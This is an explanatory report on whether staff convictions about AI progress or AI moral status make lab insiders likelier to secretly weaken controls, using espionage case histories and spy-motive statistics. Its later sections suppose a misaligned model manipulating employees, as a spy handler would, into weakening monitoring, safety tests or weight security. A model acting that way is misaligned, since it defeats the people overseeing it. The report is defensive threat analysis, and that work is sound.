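# Ideological Sympathy as a Vulnerability Among AI Lab Staff

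## The concern and how to state it precisely

Companies that build the most advanced AI systems depend on their own staff to keep those systems in check. Staff hold the access keys, run the safety tests and decide what to release. Some also strongly believe that AI's benefits are too large to delay, or that AI systems may deserve moral consideration or rights. Ideological sympathy here means a conviction that makes AI progress or AI systems themselves seem worth helping. The concern is that such a conviction could make a staff member more willing to accept a model's or an outsider's argument for weakening the controls on AI, and then to act on it in secret.

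No public case has come to light of a lab employee doing this out of sympathy for an AI. Among insider cases at AI companies that have reached the courts, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) lists mainly alleged thefts of trade secrets. For example, US prosecutors charged a Google employee with taking AI secrets to start his own company in China, and Yahoo sued an engineer whom it accuses of taking hundreds of thousands of pages of source code. The lack of public cases is weak evidence that none have occurred, because a company has little reason to publicize a betrayal by its own staff. Anyone assessing the risk has to reason indirectly, from what lab staff have done openly, what spies have done in governments, and what psychologists know about persuasion in general.

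A few terms need fixed meanings. An insider is a person with authorized access to an organization's systems, information or decisions. Insider threat is the risk that an insider uses that access to cause harm, whatever the motive. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (2026), which takes its definition from US government documents, counts harm to an organization's mission, people, facilities, information and networks, and goes on to treat AI models as insiders too. Here the word always means a person. A control is any rule, technical barrier or human check that limits what a model or a member of staff can do. (The research field called AI control is a separate matter.)

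### What a lab guards, and who can weaken it

The most obvious asset is the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Whoever copies them can train away the model's safety behavior and run it elsewhere without anyone watching. Some developers have publicly committed to securing their weights against insiders, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), while others have made no public security commitments. The engineers who store, move and run the models are best placed to copy the weights.

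Training runs are open to less noticeable interference. Banerjee and Aarne (2026) point out in *AI Integrity* that most of the data for the later stages of training comes from private sources, so tampering with it usually requires inside access. They also suspect that companies vet this data less strictly than data from the public internet. Safety tests depend on the people who write, run and score them, any of whom could narrow a test or soften a finding. Monitoring depends on the security staff who choose what to log and which alerts to follow up, and executives make the release decisions.

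Senior and junior insiders pose different risks. Banerjee and Aarne observe that senior leaders can often override security controls, can pass off unusual access as a business need, and may influence the reviews that should catch them. Junior researchers and engineers lack that authority, but they work directly on training pipelines, data and weights, and their actions attract less notice. The TrojAI report concluded from a thinly documented incident that even a junior insider could substantially threaten a model.

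In *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026) note that companies run their most capable models internally for weeks or months before a possible release, and that some staff use "helpful-only" versions without the usual safety filters. They sort the possible damage into sabotage of the company's research, direct misuse of a model, such as for a cyberattack, and theft of the weights. They also quote Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, in which the company conceded that defending against sophisticated insiders would take more investment in security than it had made so far.

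### The convictions at issue

Accelerationism is the view that AI should advance as fast as possible because its benefits are so large. If AI is going to cure diseases, then more people die with every month of delay, and a control that holds up a release contributes to those deaths. An accelerationist can accept that controls reduce risk and still think they aren't worth the delay.

Another conviction is that AI systems may have moral status, meaning that they matter morally for their own sake, as a person does but a chair does not. The term "AI welfare" covers both what would be good or bad for AI systems and the work to protect their interests. Someone who thinks a model may have moral status could come to believe that confining, monitoring or retraining the model wrongs it.

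The idea has supporters inside the labs. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher at Anthropic, argued in a May 2025 essay that "near-term AIs might well be conscious". He denied saying that AI is slavery, but asked readers to imagine a world on the verge of inventing slavery and deciding against it. *‘Suicidal Compassion’* (Sibarium, 2026), a hostile article in the conservative Washington Free Beacon, presents such views as alarming in people who shape a model's values. Yet it also reports that Anthropic hired Carlsmith to work on AI safety and reduce the risk of an AI takeover, so he holds the belief while working on the dangers it supposedly makes worse. The Cipher Brief's *A warning about ‘model welfare’* (2026) rejects the underlying claim, saying that AIs are not conscious, do not suffer and have no rights. That dispute matters for ethics, but it cannot settle the security question, because whether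 a belief is true does not determine whether the person who holds it will break rules.

Successionism is the view that it would be acceptable or good for AI to replace humanity. An accelerationist objects to the burdens that controls impose, but a successionist may disagree with their purpose, since many controls exist to keep people in charge.

The belief that powerful technology should be shared openly predates modern AI and has deep roots in science and open-source software. Its supporters often argue that secrecy concentrates power in a few firms. To someone who holds this belief strongly enough, copying a model's weights out of a company could look like publication rather than theft. But the *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that stolen weights would carry risks similar to those of openly released weights, potentially with none of the mitigations.

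Fear of AI is a conviction that can motivate insiders just as admiration can. *'Gambling with our lives'* (Gold, Goillandeau and Goldman, 2026) reports that a researcher who quit Anthropic in September 2026 said the people building AI "earnestly believe it could kill us all", and that a senior colleague publicly agreed. A frightened employee might leak documents to stop a project, or deliberately slow it down. An assessment limited to staff who are fond of AI will miss these employees.

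### Four things a person with a conviction can do

Holding a belief is different from open advocacy, whistleblowing and covert circumvention. An employee who advocates openly may propose a looser rule at a meeting or make the argument outside the company. Staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have joined public campaigns to influence policy, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI and Anthropic Are Facing Pressure From Within* (2026). Whistleblowing means reporting a danger or wrongdoing to someone who can act on it, bypassing management if necessary. The law protects only some forms of it. Covert circumvention means secretly weakening or bypassing a control.

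Only covert circumvention is betrayal. An engineer who tells a meeting that the company should stop monitoring a model because monitoring is cruel has betrayed no one, however bad the idea. Secretly switching the monitoring off would betray the company, even if the monitoring was useless. Managers can refuse a proposal, and a regulator can investigate a complaint and find it baseless, but nobody else can contest a secret change, because they don't know about it.

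Real events can be harder to classify. In the fall of 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers who, it said, had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". *OpenAI Ousts Three Safety Researchers for Allegedly Mishandling 'Sensitive Information'* (Wright, 2026) cites the Wall Street Journal for the allegation that the material went to an outside AI safety organization. The three disputed their dismissals in an open letter and warned of a "chilling" effect on other employees (Dent, 2026, *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*). They also accused the company of putting corporate interests ahead of safety (ABC News, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*).

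The sharing was covert circumvention of a rule about information if OpenAI's account is right and it was done secretly, but it was closer to whistleblowing if the researchers were warning outsiders of a danger. The public record does not establish which it was. In either case, the researchers seem to have been motivated by worry about AI, and OpenAI's complaint is about confidential information and does not suggest that anyone loosened the restraints on a model.

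### From a belief to a failed control

"True believers are a security risk" is too vague to confirm or refute. It becomes testable when broken into the conditions that must all hold before harm follows.

| Link | What has to happen | What could test it |
|---|---|---|
| Belief | A member of staff holds one of the convictions | Surveys of lab staff |
| Argument | A model or an outsider gives that person a case for weakening a control | Records of conversations with models, reports of outside approaches |
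| Acceptance | The person comes to think the case is right | Experiments on persuasion |
| Act | The person weakens the control in secret, instead of objecting, resigning or reporting | Histories of past insiders |
| Failure | No other barrier or colleague stops it | Staged attempts to get past the controls |

The argument could also come from an AI system. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (Dassanayake, Demetroudi et al., July 2025) warns that employees could become passionate advocates for an AI system in good faith. The paper describes this as a possibility and reports no actual case.

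For one member of staff over a given period, the chance of harm by this route is a product of five probabilities, each of which assumes that the earlier links have held:

P(harm) = P(belief) × P(argument) × P(acceptance) × P(act) × P(failure)

Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that 1,000 people have sensitive access and 200 of them hold the belief. Of those 200, 100 encounter a serious argument for weakening a control, 10 accept it, and one acts on it in secret. If the remaining barriers stop half of all attempts, the lab should expect 0.5 successful breaches. Barriers that stop nine attempts in ten would cut this to 0.1, even if nobody's beliefs changed. However, the lab cannot simply use the failure rate from routine checks in this calculation, because an insider who knows the system will pick the control most likely to fail.

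The most doubtful step is from accepting an argument to acting on it in secret, because a person who accepts it can still act openly, as the employees who resigned or joined public campaigns in 2026 did. Those cases do not show how common open action is, since people who act in secret appear in the news only if they are caught.

The product also describes only believers. Other employees can hear the same argument and accept it, and a risk that all employees share is no reason to single out believers. Comparing the two groups means asking whether believers start closer to acting and whether they are easier to persuade to act, two questions that people often confuse.

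On a hypothetical scale of willingness, a person acts at 10. A believer starts at 7 and a skeptic at 3, and the same argument moves each of them up by 4. Only the believer passes 10 and acts, but the argument affected both equally, and he acted only because he started higher. If both had started at 3 and the argument had moved the believer by 8 and the skeptic by 4, the believer would have been easier to move.

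A survey taken before anyone hears an argument can measure people's initial views, but measuring how much the argument changes them requires an experiment in which randomly chosen people hear it and others do not. If believers agree with an argument more often than other people after reading it, they may have agreed with it already. The scale is supposed to measure willingness to break a control secretly, and a person can think a control is wrong without being willing to do that.

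The answers also call for different precautions. If believers only start closer to acting, some may act without prompting, and shielding staff from persuasive models will not stop them. If believers are easier to persuade, what a model says to staff is itself a security concern, and monitoring those conversations makes more sense.

Security papers published in 2026 leave both questions open. Delaney and colleagues list "misguided ideological motivations" among the reasons an insider might go rogue, along with personal grievances and work for foreign adversaries. As evidence on motive, they want companies to report background checks, security violations and counts of employees flagged for concerning behavior, but none of these would show what staff believe about AI or how they respond to an argument. Banerjee and Aarne also list ideology as a motive. They rate insiders "moderately likely"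 to attack the integrity of an AI system, but they base this rating on the deterrent of prosecution weighed against the advantages of access, and they give no figure for how often ideology is the reason. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) draws on more than 20 industry leaders, officials and other experts. Its agenda includes vetting personnel for access to sensitive AI capabilities, but this was not among the ten priorities the experts scored as most important.

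## Studying past cases of betrayal from conviction

Governments have long dealt with insiders who gave away secrets for a cause. These cases are the closest available evidence on how a person who accepts an argument comes to act on it in secret, which is the least certain step between a belief and a failed control. All seven cases below come from espionage or government leaks, not AI companies.

The cases are also famous, which makes them a skewed sample. Someone who shared a spy's beliefs but never acted on them leaves no case file, and neither does a spy who was never caught. The cases can show how conviction sometimes leads to betrayal, but not how often it does.

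### The atomic scientists

Klaus Fuchs, a physicist, joined the German Communist Party as a student and fled to Britain after Hitler took power in 1933. In 1941 he started work on the British atomic bomb project, and within months he asked a fellow German communist to put him in touch with Soviet intelligence. He passed on secrets until 1949, first in Britain, then in New York and at Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory where the United States built the bomb, and finally at Harwell, Britain's nuclear research center.

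In his confession of January 1950, Fuchs said he had completely trusted Soviet policy. He had believed the Western Allies were deliberately letting Germany and the Soviet Union fight each other to the death, so he did not hesitate to help the Soviets. He described keeping his friendships and his spying in "two separate compartments" of his mind. After the war he began to doubt Soviet policy and, by his own account, held some information back, but he kept meeting his contact. He once accepted £100, which he described as a token of his commitment to the cause.

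MI5, the British security service, had a 1934 report, originally from the German police, that Fuchs was a communist. Its officers gave the report little weight, partly because it came from the Nazis, and cleared him for secret work more than once. American codebreakers eventually exposed him by decrypting Soviet telegrams. A British court sentenced him to 14 years, and he served nine.

Theodore Hall was 18 when he started work at Los Alamos in 1944. That fall, on leave in New York, he and a college friend looked for someone who would take his notes to the Soviets, and they tried more than one contact before they succeeded. Nobody had recruited Hall; he had decided for himself that an American monopoly on the bomb would be dangerous after the war. Decrypted Soviet telegrams later pointed to him, but he admitted nothing when the FBI questioned him in 1951. Prosecutors could not use the telegrams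 in court without revealing that the United States was reading them, and Hall was never charged. In a 1997 statement to two biographers, he admitted that he had been wrong about the nature of the Soviet state but still thought that his younger self had been right in essence.

### Ana Montes

Ana Montes spied for Cuba for 16 years as an analyst at the US Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA). Her case is unusually well documented because her plea agreement required her to answer investigators' questions. The Department of Defense Inspector General's *Review of the Actions Taken to Deter, Detect and Investigate* (2005) draws on more than 40 transcripts of the questioning.

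As a graduate student at Johns Hopkins University in the early 1980s, she came to believe that the United States was killing innocent people by supporting the Contras, rebels fighting Nicaragua's left-wing government. Most of the students and professors around her also thought the policy unjust. In the summer of 1984, a fellow student who secretly worked for Cuba, and who apparently knew of her criticisms, asked whether she would meet some friends. They supposedly needed someone to translate Spanish press reports on Nicaragua into English.

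The person she met worked for Cuban intelligence. Over dinner in New York that December, Montes agreed without hesitation to help Nicaragua through the Cubans. She also agreed to write them a short autobiography and to visit Cuba, and she made the trip secretly in March 1985. That September she moved from a paralegal job at the Justice Department to the DIA, which gave her access to far more useful secrets. She always insisted that applying there was her own idea, but during plea negotiations her own lawyer stated that the Cubans had steered her to the agency and helped with her application, so her account of herself should be treated with some caution.

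Montes told investigators that she had a "moral right" to give Cuba information and could not have lived with herself otherwise. She knew it was illegal and said she would have refused any payment. But officials who assessed her attributed her decision partly to a self-serving wish to retaliate against authority.

The Cubans handled her carefully. She chose what to tell them, refused tasks outside her own job, and memorized information so she never had to carry a document out of the building. She spoke of working "with" the Cubans, never "for" them. Around 1988, when she fell out with a close friend who was also a Cuban agent, the Cubans made a special effort to assure her that they trusted her.

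Montes's reasons for spying changed. In 1990 Nicaraguans elected Violeta Chamorro president, and the policy that had first outraged Montes no longer mattered. She kept passing on information about Nicaragua anyway while she looked for a way to work on Cuba, which she found in 1993. By then she had concluded that the United States might invade Cuba. This new conviction may have kept her spying, or she may have needed a new reason to continue.

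The DIA had several chances to stop her. Around the time she left the Justice Department, an official there suggested that her opposition to US policy on Nicaragua made her disloyal. When an investigator raised the subject in 1986, she answered that citizens have a right to disagree with their government. The same background check raised doubts about her honesty, but officials could not agree whether these were a security or personnel matter and took no formal action. In 1991 she admitted giving false information on her job application. A reviewer worried about her tendency to "twist the truth", but the agency renewed her access. She also passed a polygraph test.

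Many colleagues knew her views on Nicaragua and Cuba, but apparently none found them extreme enough to worry about. After the 1986 interview she became more careful about voicing them. In 1996 a coworker reported her, citing her opposition to US policy and her conduct around a crisis in which Cuba shot down two civilian planes. A DIA agent interviewed her but could not substantiate the suspicion, and her superiors kept giving her awards.

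Camp (2019), in *Lessons Learned from Historical Counterintelligence Case Studies*, recounts what happened next, drawing on a book by one of the DIA investigators. In 2000 the investigator learned that the FBI was looking for an unidentified Cuban agent and thought of Montes within minutes. The FBI arrested her in September 2001, when she was about to join a team supporting the war in Afghanistan. She left prison in January 2023, after serving most of a 25-year sentence. One counterintelligence official told the Department of Defense Inspector General that "we only really catch the dumb spies", and that they had found Montes by luck. If so, any list of cases omits the most careful ideological spies.

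### Victor Manuel Rocha

Rocha worked for Cuba even longer and rose much higher. He was a US diplomat from 1981 to 2002, with postings at the White House and in Havana, and ended his career there as ambassador to Bolivia. According to the Justice Department's *Former U.S. Ambassador and National Security Council Official Admits to Secretly Acting*, he admitted that he had been a covert agent since 1973 and had sought his State Department job to further that role. He pleaded guilty to two counts in April 2024, and the judge immediately sentenced him to the maximum of 15 years.

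*Prosecutors aim to strip U.S. citizenship from diplomat-turned-spy* (Goodman and Mustian, 2026) reports that Rocha first connected with Cuban intelligence in Chile, where he was on a student program in the last days of Salvador Allende's socialist government. Who approached whom is not public. He then took master's degrees at Harvard and Georgetown at Havana's direction. Rocha thus committed to Cuba before his graduate training and diplomatic career, whereas Montes had finished her coursework and already worked for the government when Cuba's agent approached her.

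The best evidence of Rocha's beliefs comes from 2022 and 2023, when an FBI agent posing as his new Cuban contact recorded their meetings. Rocha called the United States "the enemy", praised Fidel Castro and boasted that his work had "strengthened the Revolution". He thought he was talking to a comrade, so he may have exaggerated his achievements. But he had little apparent reason to invent the loyalty decades after leaving the government.

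Several warnings about Rocha came to nothing. Goodman and Mustian report that a CIA veteran received a tip almost two decades ago that Rocha was a double agent. The CIA had also known since 1987 that Castro had a "super mole" in the US government, and some officials suspected Rocha. Exactly what he gave Cuba is still unknown.

In May 2026 the Justice Department sued to revoke Rocha's citizenship. It alleges that he lied in his 1978 citizenship application when he declared, under penalty of perjury, that he believed in the US Constitution and had not supported communism. If the allegation is right, an official asked Rocha directly about his beliefs and got a false answer, which shows that such questions can miss people who have something to hide.

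### Two recent cases

Asif Rahman joined the CIA in 2016. On October 17, 2024, he printed two top secret documents about Israel's plans to attack Iran, photographed them and sent them to people who weren't authorized to see them. The documents were on social media by the next day. He had also shared other classified documents that year, according to the Justice Department's *Former CIA analyst sentenced to over three years in prison*. He pleaded guilty in January 2025, and that June a judge sentenced him to three years and one month.

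The evidence that Rahman acted from ideology is thin, though many people would classify his case that way. ABC News' *Judge orders CIA analyst accused of Israel-Iran leak held pending trial* reports that a prosecutor told the court Rahman had an ideological motive. But the prosecutor reached this conclusion essentially by elimination, reasoning that Rahman had access to a multimillion-dollar family trust and so did not need money. The prosecutor did not say what the ideology was.

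The Intercept's *Trump Appointee Wanted to Lock Up CIA Leaker for a Decade* (2025) reports that the defense attributed Rahman's leak to a "misguided" belief that he could advance peace and to trauma from a posting in Iraq. Lawyers seeking a short sentence have good reason to present their client as well-meaning and unwell. The Dissenter's *CIA Analyst Sentenced To Prison For Releasing Documents On Israel's Plans*, an account openly hostile to the prosecution, adds that the government conceded he had not intended to injure the United States. Who received the documents from him, and who first suggested sending them, is not public.

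Nathan Laatsch was much more explicit about his motive. He was a computer specialist who worked with the DIA's Insider Threat Division, which tries to catch employees who betray the agency. In March 2025 the FBI learned of an email in which he offered classified information to a friendly foreign government. He wrote that he did not share the Trump administration's values and wanted to support those that the United States "at one time stood for". The government was Germany, according to a Washington Post report cited by ClearanceJobs, a news site for people with security clearances.

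Laatsch had blacked out his name and photograph on pictures of his government ID cards, but left enough visible for the FBI to identify him. An undercover agent then posed as a foreign official. ALXnow's *Alexandria man pleads guilty to providing classified information to a foreign government* reports that surveillance cameras filmed him copying notes by hand at his desk and stuffing them into his socks. On May 1 he left a thumb drive in a park for the supposed official.

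A week later, he asked for citizenship of the foreign country, according to the Justice Department's *U.S. government employee arrested for attempting to provide classified information*. He added that he was "not opposed to other compensation" but did not need it. Agents arrested him on May 29, 2025. He pleaded guilty on August 26, 2026, and awaits sentencing on January 27, 2027. His only handler was an FBI agent, so we cannot tell from this case how far a real handler would have taken him.

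### Fritz Kolbe

Fritz Kolbe betrayed his government for a cause that almost everyone now considers right. He worked in the German Foreign Ministry during the Second World War and hated the Nazis. In August 1943, with the help of a like-minded colleague, he got himself sent to Switzerland as a courier and brought dozens of classified documents with him. A friend offered Kolbe's services to the British, who refused, probably because they suspected a German trap, and then to the Americans. Allen Dulles, who later ran the CIA, took Kolbe on and had his story checked thoroughly. By the end of the war Kolbe had handed over more than 2,600 documents.

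Camp tells this story in a short case study, written for a graduate course and based largely on a biography and a historian's article. Kolbe asked for no money. He said he wanted to shorten the war and spare concentration camp inmates further suffering, and he told the Americans that fighting such a government was "not only one's right but one's duty". After the war many Germans regarded him as a traitor.

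Kolbe's words are very close to those of Montes, who also spoke of a right and an obligation. Both acted for people they saw as victims, and both put conscience above the law. Sincerity and self-sacrifice are therefore little evidence that a cause is good, and a security officer who studied only Kolbe's psychology could not have known he was on the right side. But an official who openly opposed the Nazi regime risked death, whereas Montes could have resigned and campaigned against the Contras. The position of AI lab staff is much closer to hers, although they can lose their jobs for dissenting.

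### What recurs and what does not

| Person | Belief | First approach | Argument for the act | Access | Duration | What colleagues or vetting missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fuchs | Communism | His own, through a fellow communist | The Allies were letting the Soviet Union bleed | Bomb research | 1941–1949 | MI5 discounted a report of his communism |
| Hall | An American nuclear monopoly would be dangerous | His own, with a friend | No country should have the bomb alone | Research at Los Alamos | From 1944 | Contact with the Soviets during the war |
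| Montes | US policy in Latin America was unjust | A fellow student working for Cuba | A moral duty to help the victims | Intelligence on Central America and Cuba | 1985–2001 | Signs of dishonesty; a coworker's report |
| Rocha | Loyalty to the Cuban Revolution | Not public | Strengthening the Revolution | Senior diplomatic posts | 1973–2023 | Warnings to the CIA |
| Rahman | Uncertain; the defense cited peace | Not public | Advancing peace | Top secret documents | Months in 2024 | Earlier leaks that year |
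| Laatsch | Opposition to the Trump administration | His own, by email | Defending values the country had abandoned | DIA computer systems | March–May 2025 | No known warning before the FBI's tip |
| Kolbe | Opposition to the Nazis | His own, through a friend | A duty to fight the regime and shorten the war | Foreign Ministry documents | 1943–1945 | His trip to Switzerland as a courier |

Fuchs, Hall, Montes, Laatsch and Kolbe held the beliefs that motivated them before any known contact with a foreign service. Rocha probably did too, though there is little public evidence about his youth. This pattern is less informative than it looks, because it holds almost by definition. People call a spy ideological when the belief clearly came first.

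Still, the cases suggest that persuasion played a small part at the start. Hall, Kolbe and Laatsch went looking for someone to help, and Fuchs asked for an introduction. Montes needed an invitation, but she accepted it on the spot. All five seem to have been close to acting already, lacking only an opportunity. Whether they were also easier to persuade than other people is unknown, because there is no record of how a skeptic responded to a dinner invitation like the one Montes received.

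Montes's case also shows that a belief by itself is a poor predictor of betrayal. Most of the students and professors around her when the Cubans found her opposed the same policy, so a rule that flagged everyone with her opinions would have flagged much of the department. There is no sign that more than a few of those people ever worked for Cuba.

Handlers seem to matter more for keeping a spy going than for creating one. Hall and Kolbe had decided to pass on secrets before they had handlers. The Cubans reassured Montes when a friendship broke down and let her feel that she was in charge, and Rocha was still calling his contacts comrades after several decades. Handlers also gave both of them training and safe ways to communicate, which help explain how they were able to spy for so long.

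Recruiters use small first steps whether or not ideology motivates the recruit. The request for translations that led Montes toward spying sounded harmless. Camp describes the same method in a spy ring run for profit by Clyde Conrad, an American soldier in Germany during the Cold War. Conrad asked one recruit to carry some cash and photograph people he was meeting, and only later to steal secrets. Volunteers may skip this stage, as Kolbe did when he brought secret documents to his first meeting.

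None of the seven seems to have needed money, but that is weak evidence of their motive. *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947* (Herbig, 2017) reports that 68% of the 67 Americans who began espionage-related offenses between 1990 and 2015 received no payment. That figure covers spies with every kind of motive, including some who were caught before they had passed on anything. A rich leaker may be angry or unwell, and Laatsch had a political cause but also asked for a new passport.

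The seven have little else in common. Hall was a teenager and Rocha became an ambassador. Montes spied undetected for 16 years, and the FBI stopped Laatsch within three months. They were also found out in different ways. Laatsch gave himself away in his first email, while Fuchs and Hall were unlucky that codebreakers were reading Soviet messages.

### From a handler to a model

A model has no embassy and cannot invite an engineer to dinner or offer a safe home abroad. But it can talk to an employee every day, whereas Montes usually saw her handlers once every two or three weeks.

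Cuban intelligence needed an agent among the students to find Montes. An AI company gives its staff its model to use, and an employee who doubts a safety rule may well mention this while asking for help with a task. The model could then do much of what her handlers did. It could present a forbidden act as help for someone in need, ask for a small favor first, and reassure the employee when they have second thoughts. Even a model with no secret plan could strengthen an employee's conviction by being too eager to agree. No public case shows a model cultivating a lab employee in this way, so the comparison describes only a possibility.

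A model might have an advantage over a handler because it could plead for looser controls on its own behalf. The Cuban officer spoke for Nicaraguans whom Montes never had to meet. An employee who believes that AI systems have moral status would be talking to the supposed victim, and may resemble a guard who grows fond of a prisoner more than a spy with a handler.

Spies also need someone to receive their secrets, and the search for a recipient often fails or exposes them. The British sent Kolbe away, and Laatsch's offer brought the FBI to him. An employee who secretly switched off a monitor or weakened a safety test would need no recipient and so would avoid that risk. Stealing model weights is more like traditional espionage, because the thief still has to get the files out and give them to someone or run them somewhere.

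The seven cases are a better guide to theft and leaks than to sabotage of a test, because all seven insiders passed on information, or tried to, and none is known to have disabled a safeguard. Espionage is also a serious crime with a well-known penalty, whereas an employee who quietly narrows an evaluation may break only a company rule and may not think of it as betrayal.

A lab also has some advantages over the employers in these past cases. A foreign intelligence service can pursue one person for decades, keeping the same aims even as handlers change. A model's ability to do anything similar depends partly on what it remembers between conversations, which the lab can limit. The lab may also be able to read the conversations. Montes met her handlers in restaurants the Cubans had chosen, but an employee who uses an internal model is talking on the employer's own system. A lab that keeps records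 of these conversations could notice a model repeatedly arguing against its restrictions, or an employee asking it how to get around one. It could not see a conversation the employee has at home with another company's model.

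## Estimating how often ideology is the motive

To estimate how often insiders betray their employers for a cause, researchers have to gather every offender they can find and sort them by motive. The main American studies come from the Defense Personnel and Security Research Center (PERSEREC), which the US Department of Defense set up in 1986 after a series of spy scandals. PERSEREC keeps a database of Americans who committed espionage or related offenses. Herbig's 2017 report on the database covers 209 people from 1947 to 2015. The figures concern espionage and government leaks, not AI labs.

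### How PERSEREC assigns motives

PERSEREC's coders worked mostly from newspapers, biographies and other published accounts. They looked for missing facts in classified files, but they did not interview the spies. PERSEREC also included people who were never convicted because they defected, killed themselves before trial or received immunity, as long as the evidence against them was clear.

The coders chose each person's motives from a list of seven: money, divided loyalties, disgruntlement, coercion, thrills, recognition and ingratiation (a wish to please a friend, relative or handler). If someone had several motives, the coders ranked them. For Tai Shen Kuo, a businessman who gathered US secrets for China, they ranked money first, divided loyalties second and thrills third.

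Herbig acknowledges that this ranking is subjective. She prefers evidence from the time of the crime, because captured spies tend to view their earlier intentions favorably. For some people, though, the only evidence is the explanation they gave after their arrest, and defendants awaiting sentence have a reason to sound principled.

The category of divided loyalties is also broad. It covers any commitment to another country or cause that a person puts before the United States, so it includes both a convinced communist who helps Cuba and an immigrant who helps the country where he was born. Divided loyalties played some part for 30 of the people who began offending since 1990, and 17 of those 30 were naturalized citizens. Many of them may have felt loyal to a homeland rather than a cause. AI staff who sympathize with AI systems are devoted to a cause, so the category probably overstates how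 often a motive like theirs leads to espionage.

It may also leave out some people who acted from conviction. Laatsch, for example, thought he was defending values that his own country had abandoned. He did not clearly put another country or cause first, so a coder could reasonably classify him as disgruntled instead.

### Counting motives and counting people

In the summary of her 2017 report, Herbig writes that since 1990 money was a motive for 28% and divided loyalties for 22%. These are percentages of the 134 motives that coders found among the 67 people who began offending in that period, though they are easily misread as percentages of the people. Money played some part for 37 of the 67 people (55%) and divided loyalties for 30 (45%).

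A different table in the same report gives each person's only or strongest motive. By that measure, money and divided loyalties were almost level.

| Period in which the person began | People | Money the main or only motive | Divided loyalties the main or only motive | Divided loyalties played any part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1947–1979 | 68 | 30 (44%) | 15 (22%) | 17 (25%) |
| 1980–1989 | 74 | 47 (64%) | 13 (18%) | 18 (24%) |
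| 1990–2015 | 67 | 25 (37%) | 24 (36%) | 30 (45%) |

The best estimate for the recent period is therefore that allegiance to another country or cause was the main motive in 36% of cases and played some part in 45%. The 22% in the summary measures neither of these. The numbers are also fragile. If the coders had classified just one of the 67 people under divided loyalties instead of money, divided loyalties would have ranked first.

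Payment records are not enough to establish how often ideology is the motive. Of the 94 people across all three periods who received no payment, Herbig counts only 24 who went unpaid because they were acting for a cause or another country and did not ask for money.

### Why the 2008 edition looks different

Nine years earlier, Herbig's *Changes in Espionage by Americans* (2008) gave ideology a much larger role, reporting that 57% of Americans who had begun spying since 1990 did so solely out of divided loyalties and 7% solely for money. An assessor who read only this edition could conclude that most modern spies are ideologues.

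The 57% is misleading because it leaves out everyone with mixed motives. The 2008 edition covered 37 people who began spying since 1990, and only 14 of them had a single motive. Eight of those 14 acted from divided loyalties, which is 57% of the 14 but 22% of the 37. Another nine people had divided loyalties as the strongest of several motives. Divided loyalties were therefore the only or strongest motive for 17 of the 37 (46%), compared with 10 (27%) for money.

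Even after this correction, divided loyalties were much more common than money as a motive in the 2008 edition, but no longer more common in the 2017 edition. The main reason is that the recent group grew from 37 people to 67. Between the two editions, the number of people who acted mainly for money rose by 15, while the number who acted mainly from divided loyalties rose by only seven.

Part of the change probably comes from a broader idea of espionage. The 2017 report gives more attention to leaks, illegal exports and the theft of trade secrets, and people often commit the last two for profit. But Herbig thinks the broader scope also helps explain why divided loyalties became more common than during the Cold War, so it cannot account for the whole difference. Old cases also keep coming to light, and each can change the percentages for earlier periods.

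In the 2008 edition, Herbig found that 17 of the 37 people had shown allegiance to another country or cause, but only five to communism, and those five all spied for Cuba or North Korea. A few others supported terrorist groups. Commitment to ideas rather than to a nation therefore seems to have motivated a minority of recent spies, perhaps a fifth.

### British and newer data

The Centre for the Protection of National Infrastructure (CPNI), a British government body that advised organizations on security, treated ideology and national loyalty as separate motives in its 2013 *Insider Data Collection Study*. The study examined about 120 cases from the public and private sectors. Financial gain was the primary motive in 47% of them, ideology in 20%, a desire for recognition in 14%, loyalty to friends, family or country in 14%, and revenge in 6%.

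Ideology and loyalty together make up 34% of CPNI's British cases, close to the 36% for divided loyalties in PERSEREC's recent group. The match may be a coincidence, since CPNI included loyalty to friends and family and studied a much wider range of acts. About 42% of its cases involved "process corruption", in which an insider improperly altered an internal process or system. Secretly weakening a safety test at an AI lab would be closer to process corruption than to espionage. But many of the British cases were ordinary dishonesty for money, which tends to lower the share for ideology.

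*Understanding insider threats*, published by CPNI's successor, the National Protective Security Authority (NPSA), notes that the study also includes employees who had no malicious intent when they were hired but whose loyalties changed later. Only about 6% of the cases involved someone who had joined in order to do harm. If AI labs are similar, checks at hiring will miss most of the people who eventually cause trouble, because there is nothing to find yet.

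*The Resource Exfiltration Project* (Jaros, Rhyner and colleagues, 2019) uses a newer PERSEREC dataset of Defense Department cases from 1985 to 2017. This period overlaps heavily with Herbig's, and many of the same people probably appear in both datasets. Agreement between the two would therefore be weaker evidence than agreement between studies of different offenders.

### Whether ideology is the real motive

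These counts all assume that a label such as "money" or "ideology" explains why someone became a spy, which some psychologists and psychiatrists doubt. The best-known list of motives is MICE, which stands for money, ideology, compromise (or coercion) and ego. *The Psychology of Espionage* (Charney, 2014) traces it to a memoir by Stanislav Levchenko, a KGB major who defected to the United States in 1979. The categories are loose; in a draft of the same work, *A Guide to the Psychology of Espionage* (2014), "money" covers both greed and the need to pay for a relative's medical treatment.

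The psychiatrist David Charney interviewed three imprisoned American spies, Earl Pitts, Robert Hanssen and Brian Regan, all of whom had wanted money. In a 2010 article that Herbig summarizes, he concluded that money is usually only the surface motive and that beneath it is a fear of failure, which he thought was especially strong in men. The key factor, in his view, is whether a person feels an unbearable sense of failure. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who sold secrets to Moscow, similarly said he wanted the money less for what it could buy than for what it showed about him.

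A cause might relieve the same feeling. Someone whose career has stalled could come to see himself as the secret protector of a revolution, or of a new kind of mind. John Irvin similarly argues that ideological spies act mainly for the sense of righteousness and superiority that comes from serving a cause, and use the ideology as a justification. He compares this to speeding, since nobody speeds simply because he has a car.

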